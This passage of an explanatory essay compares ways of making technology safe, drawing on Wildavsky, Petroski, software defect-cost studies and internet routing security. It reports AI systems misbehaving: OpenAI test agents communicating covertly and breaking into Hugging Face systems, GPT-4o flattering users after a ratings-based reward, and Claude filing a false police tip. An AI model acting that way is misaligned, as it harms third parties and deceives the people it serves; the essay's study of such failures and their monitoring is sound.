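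The transfer also depends on how new the critical system is. One commenter suggests that the less an attempt resembles all previous attempts combined, the more it counts as a "first" attempt. If so, a long series of small improvements would be safer than one large jump, unless some dangers appear only near the end.

The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 supports Marks's argument, since the agents misbehaved while people could still investigate and respond. But a warning gives developers a second chance only if they recognise it. Lu and Bengio note that an OpenAI team had seen unauthorised communication between agents in late May, and the broader investigation began only on July 19.

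Yudkowsky is no more hopeful about proofs. Williams-King and colleagues value formal methods because "a theorem, once proven, remains true" however intelligent the AI is. Responding to similar hopes, Yudkowsky says that proving AI safe is "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle", because the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which people studied it. The theorem would remain true of the world model, but the model may not match the conditions in which the AI is used.

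He and Soares therefore conclude, unlike Bengio, that researchers should stop pushing the frontier of AI. Scientist AI's guardrail, like any other safeguard, would have to work the first time it was used on a system capable of defeating it. If almost nothing carries over from weaker systems, early safety work cannot make such a system safe, and the premise becomes a reason not to build it.

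## The case for deploying and repairing

Supporters of the third view expect much more to carry over from one system to the next. They think engineers learn most of what they know about safety from products in use, so a company that holds a product back loses information it needs to make the next one safe. The microwave oven fits this view fairly well, since the federal standard followed reports of ovens leaking in use.

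### Wildavsky on the cost of foresight

The general argument comes from *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience means noticing a danger once it has appeared, recovering, and learning from it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually better.

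He reasoned that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever happen, and that whatever they spend on preventing the ones that never do is wasted. The dangers that do occur are often ones nobody imagined, but good monitoring and a capable repair crew are useful whatever goes wrong.

Suppose a manufacturer can list 100 ways its product might hurt someone. Five of them will happen, but nobody knows which five. Preventing each one costs $1 million, so preventing them all costs $100 million. If each accident and its repair cost $10 million, five cost $50 million, and waiting is cheaper. Above $20 million per accident, prevention is cheaper. A single hazard with a 5 percent chance of costing $1 billion is also worth $1 million to prevent, regardless of the other hazards. The case for deploying and repairing therefore depends on most accidents being fairly small.

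Wildavsky also thought precautions could do harm. Contemporary Thinkers, a site about political thinkers, gives his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. Banning it may lead manufacturers to replace it with one nobody knows much about. Safety rules also cost money that people could have spent on better food or more visits to the doctor. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic account from an advocacy group, he therefore wanted every such rule to save more people than it killed.

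In 1979, shortly after Wildavsky published an article called "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist, Wildavsky (1979) asked whether the accident had refuted his position and answered, "I think not." He wrote that accidents suggest risk is part of life.

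That is fair, but people could learn from the accident partly because the reactor's designers had anticipated the possibility of one and enclosed the reactor in a containment building.

### Petroski on failure

The American civil engineer Henry Petroski made a similar argument about his profession in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985). He treated every new design as a hypothesis that the structure will stand. A collapse refutes the hypothesis and shows engineers what they had overlooked. They learn less from a bridge that stays up, because they can't tell how close it came to falling.

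The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the standard example. Suspension bridges had done well for decades, so designers made their decks lighter and more slender. The wind shook the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to pieces in November 1940, four months after it opened. Designers then began to study the effects of wind much more carefully, often by testing models in wind tunnels.

Petroski's account only partly supports deploying and repairing. If success encourages engineers to trim their safety margins, a long run without a disaster may mean that the next one is getting closer. Some failures also reveal only what a calculation could have shown beforehand. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and an engineer could have found this by checking the change on paper.

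### OpenAI's version

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of systems and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI statement that drew press attention in March 2025, explains the reasoning. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers could then only practise for that moment, and it would make sense to treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI cites its initial decision not to release GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example.

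OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, each system serves as practice for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI is betting that developers can learn enough from weaker systems, which is the point on which Yudkowsky and his critics disagree. But it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods, and LeCun would presumably agree with that.

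Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-2 does look like an odd example of the old approach, because OpenAI released it in stages over nine months in 2019. His more serious complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the statement nudged OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Nothing in Wildavsky or Petroski requires that, since a company can believe in learning from use and still demand good evidence of safety before each release.

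OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more cautious form of the approach. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests did not cover. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that could pause a session. When staff replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the cases they missed were all minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers also need to monitor a model in use and be able to withdraw it.

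This is closer to a clinical trial than to a product launch.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Unlike a carmaker, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace the product for every user at once. Hyundai's anti-theft software had reached 41 percent of eligible cars after 22 months, whereas OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous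 version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from post-training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked like an improvement, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

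OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The results of its general behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollback shows how fast a repair can be. It also shows a problem with learning from users. Their approval helped cause the fault and then helped hide it, because people who enjoy flattery will not report it as a defect. Some testers had noticed something before the launch, so OpenAI could have learned at least part of the lesson without involving the public.

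OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future launches. This is perhaps the best argument for deploying and repairing, since repairing one model becomes part of how the company builds the next. This approach does not help with a downloadable model because, as Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out after the incident, nobody can roll it back once people have copies.

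Central control also spreads faults quickly. OpenAI delivered the bad update to all its users in two days. A single model with 500 million users is nearly the opposite of the many small units that Collingridge recommended.

### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to reconcile with this view. OpenAI staff later traced its origins to May 7, when the company was testing an unreleased model (Fortune, 2026). In early July, more than a month after an OpenAI team first saw warning signs, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service without understanding what had failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the rebuild did not know agents had been using the service to exchange messages. The tests resumed, and by July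 8 the agents were communicating again.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, and it knew that the attacker was an AI system but not whose. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had published its essay on long-running models and the value of iterative deployment on July 20, the same day its investigators connected its agents to the break-in.

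Some of the evidence still favours deploying and repairing. OpenAI found that the version of its existing monitoring system in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company had not been running the system on these tests. The instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. So the safeguards OpenAI had developed for its customers were quite good, but it had not used them in its own laboratory.

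But the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. OpenAI had no launch to delay or product to withdraw when the model's agents harmed another company, so a careful, staged public release would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of its training. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

Anthropic's case was much smaller but took longer to become known. On July 18, 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had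 marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic disclosed the case in a report that October and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### What repair requires

To repair a failure, people have to notice it, survive it and trace it to a cause. Noticing was easy with the bridges Petroski wrote about, because a collapse is obvious. A false tip in a spam folder is easy to overlook, and mistakes that an AI system hides would be even harder to notice. Deploying and repairing therefore requires spending a good deal on detection before anything goes wrong. Wildavsky would probably have approved, because monitoring is useful against dangers that nobody has predicted.

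Tracing the cause can also be difficult. Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail but could not identify the model behind it. When its staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff had to switch to a model on their own computers. Wildavsky had this sort of case in mind, where a precaution hinders people dealing with an actual danger.

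All the AI failures described here were survivable, and Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm could cover the irreversible harm that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. His argument offers less to people who have to deal with the consequences of a trial they did not agree to. OpenAI and Anthropic learned from their mistakes, but Hugging Face had to rebuild part of its systems and the Philadelphia police had to search their website's records for a false tip.

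### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement between the three views comes down to questions of fact:

- Does a repair become more expensive the longer people put it off? If it does, waiting for a new architecture and repairing after release both look worse.
- Can a safeguard reach what is already in use? Deploying and repairing depends on this.
- Can engineers find hazards before accidents reveal them? Building safety in from the start requires it, and Wildavsky thought people were usually bad at it.
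- Does built-in safety survive competition? A secure design protects few people if most of them buy a cheaper or simpler one.
- Is today's AI safety training a retrofit or part of the design? The answer determines which of the historical cases today's AI most resembles.

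## Whether defects cost more to fix the later they are found

Programmers have long believed that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. One that costs $1 to correct in the plans is supposed to cost $100 once customers have the program. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021) checked four undergraduate textbooks, and all four taught that the cost rises exponentially.

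The evidence that defects cost more to fix the later they are found is thin, and the largest study found no steep rise in cost. If the rule held for every defect, it would count heavily against both waiting for a new architecture and repairing after release. It may still hold for mistakes in a system's basic structure and for defects in products that customers already have, and a missing safeguard is often both.

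### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, first reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix the later they are found, and made the finding famous with a chart in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His data came from large projects at TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. According to O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as a change at the requirements stage, when the team is writing down what the program must do.

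Boehm also drew a flatter line for small projects, with a ratio of about 5 to 1, but people quote it less often. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, kept the figure of 100 but added the word "often". They suggested that teams could build small, noncritical programs less formally, through a series of prototypes.

Boehm (1983) explained in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* that an early mistake should cost more to fix when it is found late, because the team has by then produced designs, code, manuals and training material that depend on it, and has to redo and retest them.

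Suppose a company writes a program for 32 libraries, and the requirements identify each member by telephone number. This is a mistake, because families share telephones. The table shows the total hours needed to correct the mistake, depending on when the team notices it and how many parts of the program use the number.

| When the team notices | Work added at this stage | Ten parts use the number | One part uses it |
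|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Correct the sentence, 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| Design | Redraw the plans, 5 hours | 6 | 6 |
| Coding | Rewrite the code, 2 hours per part | 26 | 8 |
| Testing | Repeat the tests, 1 hour per part | 36 | 9 |
| After delivery | Convert the members' records, 2 hours per library | 100 | 73 |

With ten parts, the cost climbs steadily to Boehm's 100 to 1, while with one part it hardly changes during coding and testing, then jumps at delivery. If the company ran the second version on its own computer with a single set of records, it would need only one conversion, and the total would be 11 hours. So the cost of delay depends on how much of the program relies on the mistake and how many copies are installed.

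### What 171 projects showed

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2016). Many of the projects were banking systems and web portals, and some were for medical devices. The project data came from a database of 47,376 defect logs at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All the teams used the institute's Team Software Process (TSP), in which developers time their own work and review it carefully before testing. Two of the four researchers disclosed that they worked for the institute.

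Developers timed each task, leaving out interruptions. The researchers added up everyone's time on a task, including time spent finding defects and checking repairs, and divided it by the number of defects. If three people spent 30 minutes in a review and dealt with six defects, the average was 15 minutes per defect.

The researchers then grouped the defects by the phase that introduced them and compared repair times across the later phases. They used a procedure called Scott-Knott, which looks for the point where splitting the phases into two groups produces the largest difference in repair time. The split counts only if it passes two tests:

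- Repeated resampling of the data must show, with 99 percent confidence, that the difference is not due to chance.
- A repair picked at random from the slower group must have at least a 60 percent chance of taking longer than one from the faster group. This excludes differences that are real but trivial.

Here are some of the results, in minutes per defect. The first number is the median, and nine out of ten repairs took no longer than the number in brackets.

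| Phase that introduced the defect | Fixed in that phase's own review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 (42) | 33 (95) | 24 (126) |
| Design | 11 (37) | 17 (75) | 13 (40) |
| Code | 10 (35) | 14 (58) | 13 (47) |

In integration testing a team tests the parts of a program together, and in system testing it tests the whole program. None of the differences in the table passed both statistical tests. The only increase in the study that did was for defects from the planning phase, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, when developers test single parts.

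These figures differ greatly from Boehm's. The researchers concluded that the effect might be a "historical relic" that still occurs in some kinds of project. Boehm's data came from a time when programmers used punch cards, and modern tools make old code much easier to change.

The result is weaker for requirements errors, which people usually mean when they quote the rule. Their median repair time roughly doubled between the first review and system testing, and the 90th percentile tripled. Repair times varied so much that these increases could be due to chance. The study is good evidence against a 40-fold rise in projects like these, but it does not rule out a twofold or threefold one.

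ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* reports that repair time rose gently in another set of about 7,000 defects, roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. At that rate, a defect found four phases later takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. The article adds that finding defects early also costs money. For example, people may be unwilling to read a requirements document closely but happy to try out a program.

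### What the study leaves out

TSP is an unusually disciplined way to write software. The teams removed 44 percent of their defects before they began coding, so they may have caught the mistakes that would have been expensive to fix later. Teams that choose TSP probably differ from other teams, too. Menzies and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to other ways of working.

The projects were mostly small too. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six. Among those that recorded code size, the median was about 4,200 lines. Boehm's chart showed the cost of fixes rising less steeply for small projects, so the study contradicts his claim about large ones less directly than it first appears.

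The measurements also stop at delivery. The researchers reply that earlier authors had reported steep rises before delivery, including a 40-fold rise between requirements and acceptance testing, the final check with users. This is a fair answer to those authors, but a study that ended at delivery would have missed the rise in the second version of the library program, where the cost hardly changed during coding and testing and then rose eightfold after delivery.

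Averaging could also hide defects that took a long time to fix. If a team spends five hours on one serious fault and ten minutes on each of five small ones in the same task, the method records six defects of about 58 minutes each. The researchers had a good reason to count the whole task, since developers' estimates for single defects left out meetings and test runs. But counting this way makes the method less suited to finding a few very long repairs.

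### The evidence behind the rule

The older evidence is much harder to check. Menzies and colleagues searched the literature and found nine sources with real project data. Four were the 1970s studies in Boehm's book, which did not publish their data points. The other five date from 1995 to 2007, and one of these seems to rest on a survey of companies rather than measured repairs.

The IBM study from 1976 is weak evidence for the curve. It measured how much time teams saved by adding code reviews. It mentions a factor of 10 to 100 only as an anecdote, according to *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*, by a programmer who had repeated the rule in a book before checking its sources. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Laurent Bossavit, author of *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, a book on software folklore, argues that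 Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, and that one of them found a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction.

Writers have drawn different conclusions from Hughes Aircraft data, depending on which figures they picked. McConnell (2001) used the data to argue that a requirements defect still took ten times as much effort to correct in system testing as during requirements analysis. Menzies and colleagues looked at a 1998 Hughes report on more than 66,000 defects and concluded that the cost need not rise exponentially, or even rise at every phase. Both could be right, because the cost can fall between some phases and still be ten times higher by system testing.

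The most quoted source, a study attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", may not exist. Many articles reproduce a chart from it as proof that late repairs cost up to 100 times as much. In *Rubric*, a set of online notes, Bossavit traced the chart to a best-selling textbook by Roger Pressman, which cites IBM course notes from 1981. The institute was a corporate training programme, not a research body, and *Rubric* concludes that any original project data would date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from 1967. Hillel Wayne, a software consultant quoted in Slashdot's *Everyone Cites That 'Bugs Are 100x More Expensive To Fix in Production'*, says the study doesn't exist.

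None of this proves that the rule is false. People who work on software believe it strongly, and many have presumably had to repair an old mistake at great expense. In a small survey by Menzies and colleagues, practitioners agreed with it more than with any of the ten other common beliefs about software they were shown. But people remember terrible repairs better than easy ones, so their experience is a poor guide to the average repair.

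### Spacecraft

The highest figures come from engineers who build hardware and software together. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the cost of fixing a requirements error in a system such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. With the cost at the requirements stage set at 1, they gave these ranges:

| Stage at which engineers fix the error | Relative cost |
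|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Manufacturing | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

Defects plausibly cost more to fix the later they are found, since correcting a drawing is cheaper than rebuilding a satellite. The numbers are less reliable. One of the three methods used a hypothetical project, and the highest estimate for fixing a defect during operation is more than 50 times the lowest. Stecklein and colleagues also cited nine earlier sets of figures in support. Menzies and colleagues checked them and found that only Boehm's book rested on real project data, and that four of the nine were fictitious examples.

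Other figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where Stecklein worked, increase only slightly. Fixing certain noncritical software defects took 1.2 hours on average early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. The cost of fixing a serious error in a spacecraft's requirements could still rise very steeply, but these figures suggest that no single ratio can describe both kinds of error.

### Settling the architecture early

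A large project can also keep late changes cheap. In the 1980s and 1990s, TRW built CCPDS-R, a missile defence system with about a million lines of code, for the US Air Force. Walker Royce described it in a 1998 book. According to Menzies and colleagues, changes to the design took about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing, and the cost of the later changes rose only slowly. A chart from the USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering (2012) also shows that the average time per change stayed fairly stable.

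Boehm credited the team's early work on the architecture, meaning how the program is divided into parts and how those parts communicate. Boehm and Basili explain that a good architecture confines most fixes to small, self-contained modules, as in the right-hand column of the library table. CCPDS-R is therefore evidence for both designing safety in and repairing later. The team could fix things late without great expense because it had settled the hard-to-change parts early, which is close to what Collingridge meant by keeping a technology corrigible.

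Other TRW projects did less well. *The ROI of Systems Engineering* reports that 20 percent of defects caused 80 percent of the cost of rework, mostly because engineers had not defined the architecture well enough or dealt with its risks. In one project, engineers designed a network operating system for normal conditions, and most of the rework came from a risk they had neglected in the design.

Some requirements, including response time and many aspects of safety and security, depend on the whole system and can't be met by changing one module. Slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2015) describe a large system for which engineers had planned a fairly ordinary $50 million design. Meeting the specified response time required a custom architecture costing $100 million. According to the slides, building such a system quickly and tuning it later is highly risky.

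Early care has a price too. Boehm and Basili estimate that highly dependable software costs about 50 percent more per instruction to develop. If ordinary development costs 1 unit, maintaining undependable software costs about 1.5 units, and maintaining dependable software costs 15 percent less than its own development, or about 1.28. With their typical split of 30 percent development and 70 percent maintenance, the averages are

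undependable: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35

dependable: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.28 ≈ 1.35

The extra work roughly pays for itself, even without counting the damage that failures do to users. But it never recovers its cost in a program that is maintained only briefly. This gives LeCun's position some support, because if today's AI designs are about to be replaced, expensive work on their foundations has little time to pay off. It helps him only if the replacement comes soon and failures in the meantime do little damage.

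### Which late repairs are still expensive

The evidence fits a modest version of Boehm's claim. Most defects in a well-run software project cost about the same to fix at any point before delivery. A few cost far more to fix late, probably including mistakes in the architecture and defects in products that the maker cannot update centrally. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that repairs after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, but Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the data used to calculate either ratio.

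AI coding tools should reduce the work of rewriting, as Claude's reconstruction of a bioinformatics toolkit suggests. But even if an AI agent cut the rewriting and retesting of the first library program to zero hours, the total after delivery would fall only from 100 hours to 70. Most of the remaining hours would go to converting records at 32 libraries.

The cost per defect can also mislead when one early decision causes many defects. Programmers may be able to fix each memory error cheaply, but new ones keep appearing because the languages that permit them are still in use. The expensive mistake is then the choice of language, which a log of individual repairs would not record.

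To get better data, researchers would need to follow large systems for years after delivery and record the time spent on each repair separately. They would need to record whether each defect lay in the architecture or in a single part, and to count the customers' work as well as the developer's. They would also have to include repairs that an organisation considered but rejected as too expensive, such as the reactor fix that the authorities turned down before the Chernobyl accident.

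## Adding authentication to internet protocols built on trust

Internet protocols, the rules that let different computers communicate, run on equipment belonging to tens of thousands of organisations. Each organisation decides for itself whether to install a repair, so nobody can order one across the whole internet the way a company can order its own staff to fix an old mistake.

Three of these protocols, which handle routes, names and email, went into use without authentication, a check on who is sending a message. Engineers worked out how to add it long ago, but adoption has been slow and uneven. In September 2026, about 70 percent of routes matched a signed record of who may announce them. About 7 percent of domain names had working signatures in 2025, and no network was using the signatures that would protect a whole route. The number of other people who must take part before a safeguard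 helps anyone explains this difference better than the cryptography does.

### What the designers worried about

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explained what the internet's designers had been trying to do for DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that paid for the work. Their main aim was to connect existing networks that belonged to different organisations. Below that came seven goals, in order of importance:

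1. Keep communication going when networks or gateways fail. Gateways, now called routers, are the machines that join networks together.
2. Support several types of service.
3. Work over many kinds of network.
4. Let different organisations manage their own parts.
5. Be cost effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a computer.
7. Account for the resources people use.

Clark warned that a different order of design goals would have produced an entirely different network. Accounting came last because in wartime it matters more to keep messages moving than to record who sent how many, while a commercial network would have put it near the top.

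In a commentary he added in 2013, Clark noted that the list does not contain the word "security". Even the first goal was about equipment breaking down and did not hint at deliberate attacks. When he drew up requirements for a new internet in 2008, he put security first.

The first goal also led the designers to trust the computers at either end of a conversation. If gateways keep track of a conversation, it is lost when a gateway fails, so the designers kept that information in the end computers and had the gateways only pass packets along. This made the network very robust, but it left few ways to control a computer that misbehaved.

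The designers expected attacks from intruders and enemy armies, but did not expect the network's own users to attack one another. *A Flaw In The Design*, a Washington Post article (Timberg, 2015), quotes Clark as saying they knew about untrustworthy people but "we thought we could exclude them". The historian Janet Abbate compares the network they thought they were building to a classroom, and what it became to a bank.

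In December 1973 Robert Metcalfe, who later co-invented the Ethernet networking standard, warned his colleagues that outsiders could log on too easily. People had recently crashed at least two of the network's main computers under suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained an important password on a third. In November 1988, a few months after Clark's paper, a Cornell student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and crashed thousands of them. After the worm, designers of internet protocols could no longer assume that all users meant well.

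### Routes

BGP has no built-in check on who owns the addresses a network announces. When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block, however long its path, so a false announcement for part of a block can override the genuine announcement for the whole block.

In February 2008 the Pakistani authorities ordered internet providers to block YouTube. On February 24 Pakistan Telecom announced 256 addresses from YouTube's block of 1,024 as its own, so that it would receive its customers' requests and could discard them. The announcement was meant for Pakistan, but it leaked to PCCW, a large international provider, which passed it on. Goldberg's *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* reports that the false route spread within minutes, and that two-thirds or more of the internet then sent requests for YouTube to Pakistan Telecom. Engineers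 at several companies took about two hours to fix the problem by hand.

PCCW could have prevented the outage by keeping a list of the addresses its customers were entitled to announce and ignoring announcements of any others. But Goldberg calls the incentives lopsided, because PCCW would have had to maintain the list while most of the benefit would have gone to YouTube and its viewers.

The main retrofit, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), has better incentives and leaves BGP unchanged. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the networks that may announce it. Other networks download these records, verify the signatures and give their routers a list of the valid ones. The routers can then reject any announcement that contradicts the list. Signing protects the holder's own addresses, and a network that checks announcements protects its own users.

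Work on RPKI began in 2006, and the five regional registries that hand out addresses began issuing certificates in 2011. In 2014 about 4 percent of routes had records. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) cites figures from NIST, the US standards agency, of 62 to 66 percent at the start of April 2026, depending on the type of address. *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (IPinfo, 2026) reports a share of 70.3 percent by late September, up from 54.0 percent a year earlier.

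Much of that jump came from one country. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China went from 4 percent to 81 percent between April and July, after its national registry began publishing records for the big Chinese providers. One record grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Thousands of separate decisions had been raising the world figure by three or four points a year before the registry did several years' worth of signing in a few months.

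### The arithmetic of partial deployment

A signed record does nothing unless somebody checks it. Suppose owners have signed half of all routes, and 30 percent of networks reject announcements that contradict the records. Pick one route and one network at random. If signing and checking are independent, the chance that the record protects this network from a false announcement of this route is

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

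So the safeguard covers only 15 percent of the pairs, even though half of the signing is done. The real figures for early 2026 were similar. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, put valid routes at 60.3 percent in February, but checking protected only 26.6 percent of its measurement points. Multiplying the two gives 16 percent.

Operators sign first because signing takes little effort and carries little risk. They put off checking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic by mistake and losing customers.

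The protection that signing and checking provide depends on how the networks are connected. Suppose nine small networks all connect to the rest of the internet through a tenth, large one, and a false announcement arrives from outside. If only 10 percent of the networks check, meaning one of the ten, that check protects all ten if the large network does it, but a small network would protect only itself.

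Many of the largest networks now check whether routes are valid, which considerably limits the spread of invalid ones. IPinfo counted how many of the routers reporting to two public monitoring projects could see each route. A typical valid route was visible to 596 of them and a typical invalid route to two. The 16 percent figure therefore badly understates the protection for routes that have records.

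Routes without a record get no such help, since routers treat them almost exactly like valid ones. Operators can't simply start rejecting them, because a missing record isn't evidence that a route is false until nearly everyone has created records. On the NANOG mailing list (2026), a forum for network operators, one operator wrote that rejecting these routes was years away because more than 95 percent of address blocks would need a record first.

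### Signing the whole path

RPKI checks only who owns the addresses at the end of a route. An attacker can get around it by announcing a short path that ends at the rightful owner, as if the two were directly connected. The announcement passes the check, and networks that prefer short paths may send their traffic to the attacker.

BGPsec, standardised in 2017, is meant to prevent this. Each network signs the path so far, together with the name of the neighbour it is sending the announcement to. An attacker with no connection to the owner cannot produce the owner's signature on an announcement addressed to the attacker. But every network on the path must take part. APNIC's *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026) explains that a single router that does not support the signatures discards all of them.

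The table shows how this affects early adopters, assuming that networks join independently and that a route passes through four of them, including the owner and the network that receives the announcement. RPKI needs only the owner and the receiver to take part, while BGPsec needs all four.

| Share of networks taking part | Routes with origin protection (RPKI) | Routes with path protection (BGPsec) |
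|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |

The first network to install BGPsec has to pay for more computing power and memory, but it gets no benefit unless many other networks install it too.

Even a fully signed path may not help much. In a 2013 study subtitled "Is the Juice Worth the Squeeze?", Robert Lychev, Sharon Goldberg and Michael Schapira asked what BGPsec would add to RPKI while only some networks had it, given how operators were likely to choose routes. Goldberg summarises the answer as "only meager improvements". Operators care about money as well as security. If a network can reach a bank by a signed route through a provider that charges for the traffic, or by an unsigned route through a customer that pays for it, the network will probably pick the unsigned one. An attacker who offers it a cheap false route can therefore divert its traffic even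 if the network has installed BGPsec and a genuine signed route is available.

Goldberg's earlier, more hopeful research suggested that signed routes might attract paying traffic, so a few early adopters, perhaps with subsidies, could start a chain of adoption. But APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) found no production use eight years after the standard, and reported no known hardware router that supported it. Of the five software versions tested, one crashed when it received a signed message from another.

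Engineers have since turned to a weaker check that still works when only some networks use it. Under Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys connections from, and others can reject paths that contradict the list. A forger can still get past it by making the false path longer, but longer paths attract less traffic. The number of networks with such a list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), but the internet has more than 75,000 networks. APNIC (2026) expected all five regional internet registries to support ASPA by the end of 2026. However, the specification was still a draft in July, after ten years and 27 versions.

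Williams-King and colleagues cited internet routing as a case where adding security to a finished system leaves gaps. They are right about verifying the paths that routes take. The gap in verifying who owns addresses has narrowed a great deal, but that took 18 years from the YouTube outage.

### Names

The Domain Name System (DNS), which dates from 1983, translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A user's computer sends a query to a resolver, usually run by the internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the servers responsible for the name, then stores the reply for hours or days. In the original design, the resolver accepted the first reply that looked right. To forge a reply, an outsider mainly had to guess a number between 0 and 65,535 that the resolver attached to its query.

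This seemed tolerable because an attacker who guessed wrong had to wait until the stored answer expired before trying again. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com, so that the resolver has to send a new question every time. Each forged reply also contains a false address for the server responsible for all of example.com.

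Suppose the attacker can send 100 forged replies before the real one arrives. The chance of success in one round is 100 in 65,536, or about 0.15 percent. Over 1,000 rounds it is

1 − (1 − 100/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

With one try a day, 1,000 rounds would take almost three years. Kaminsky's method could get through them very quickly.

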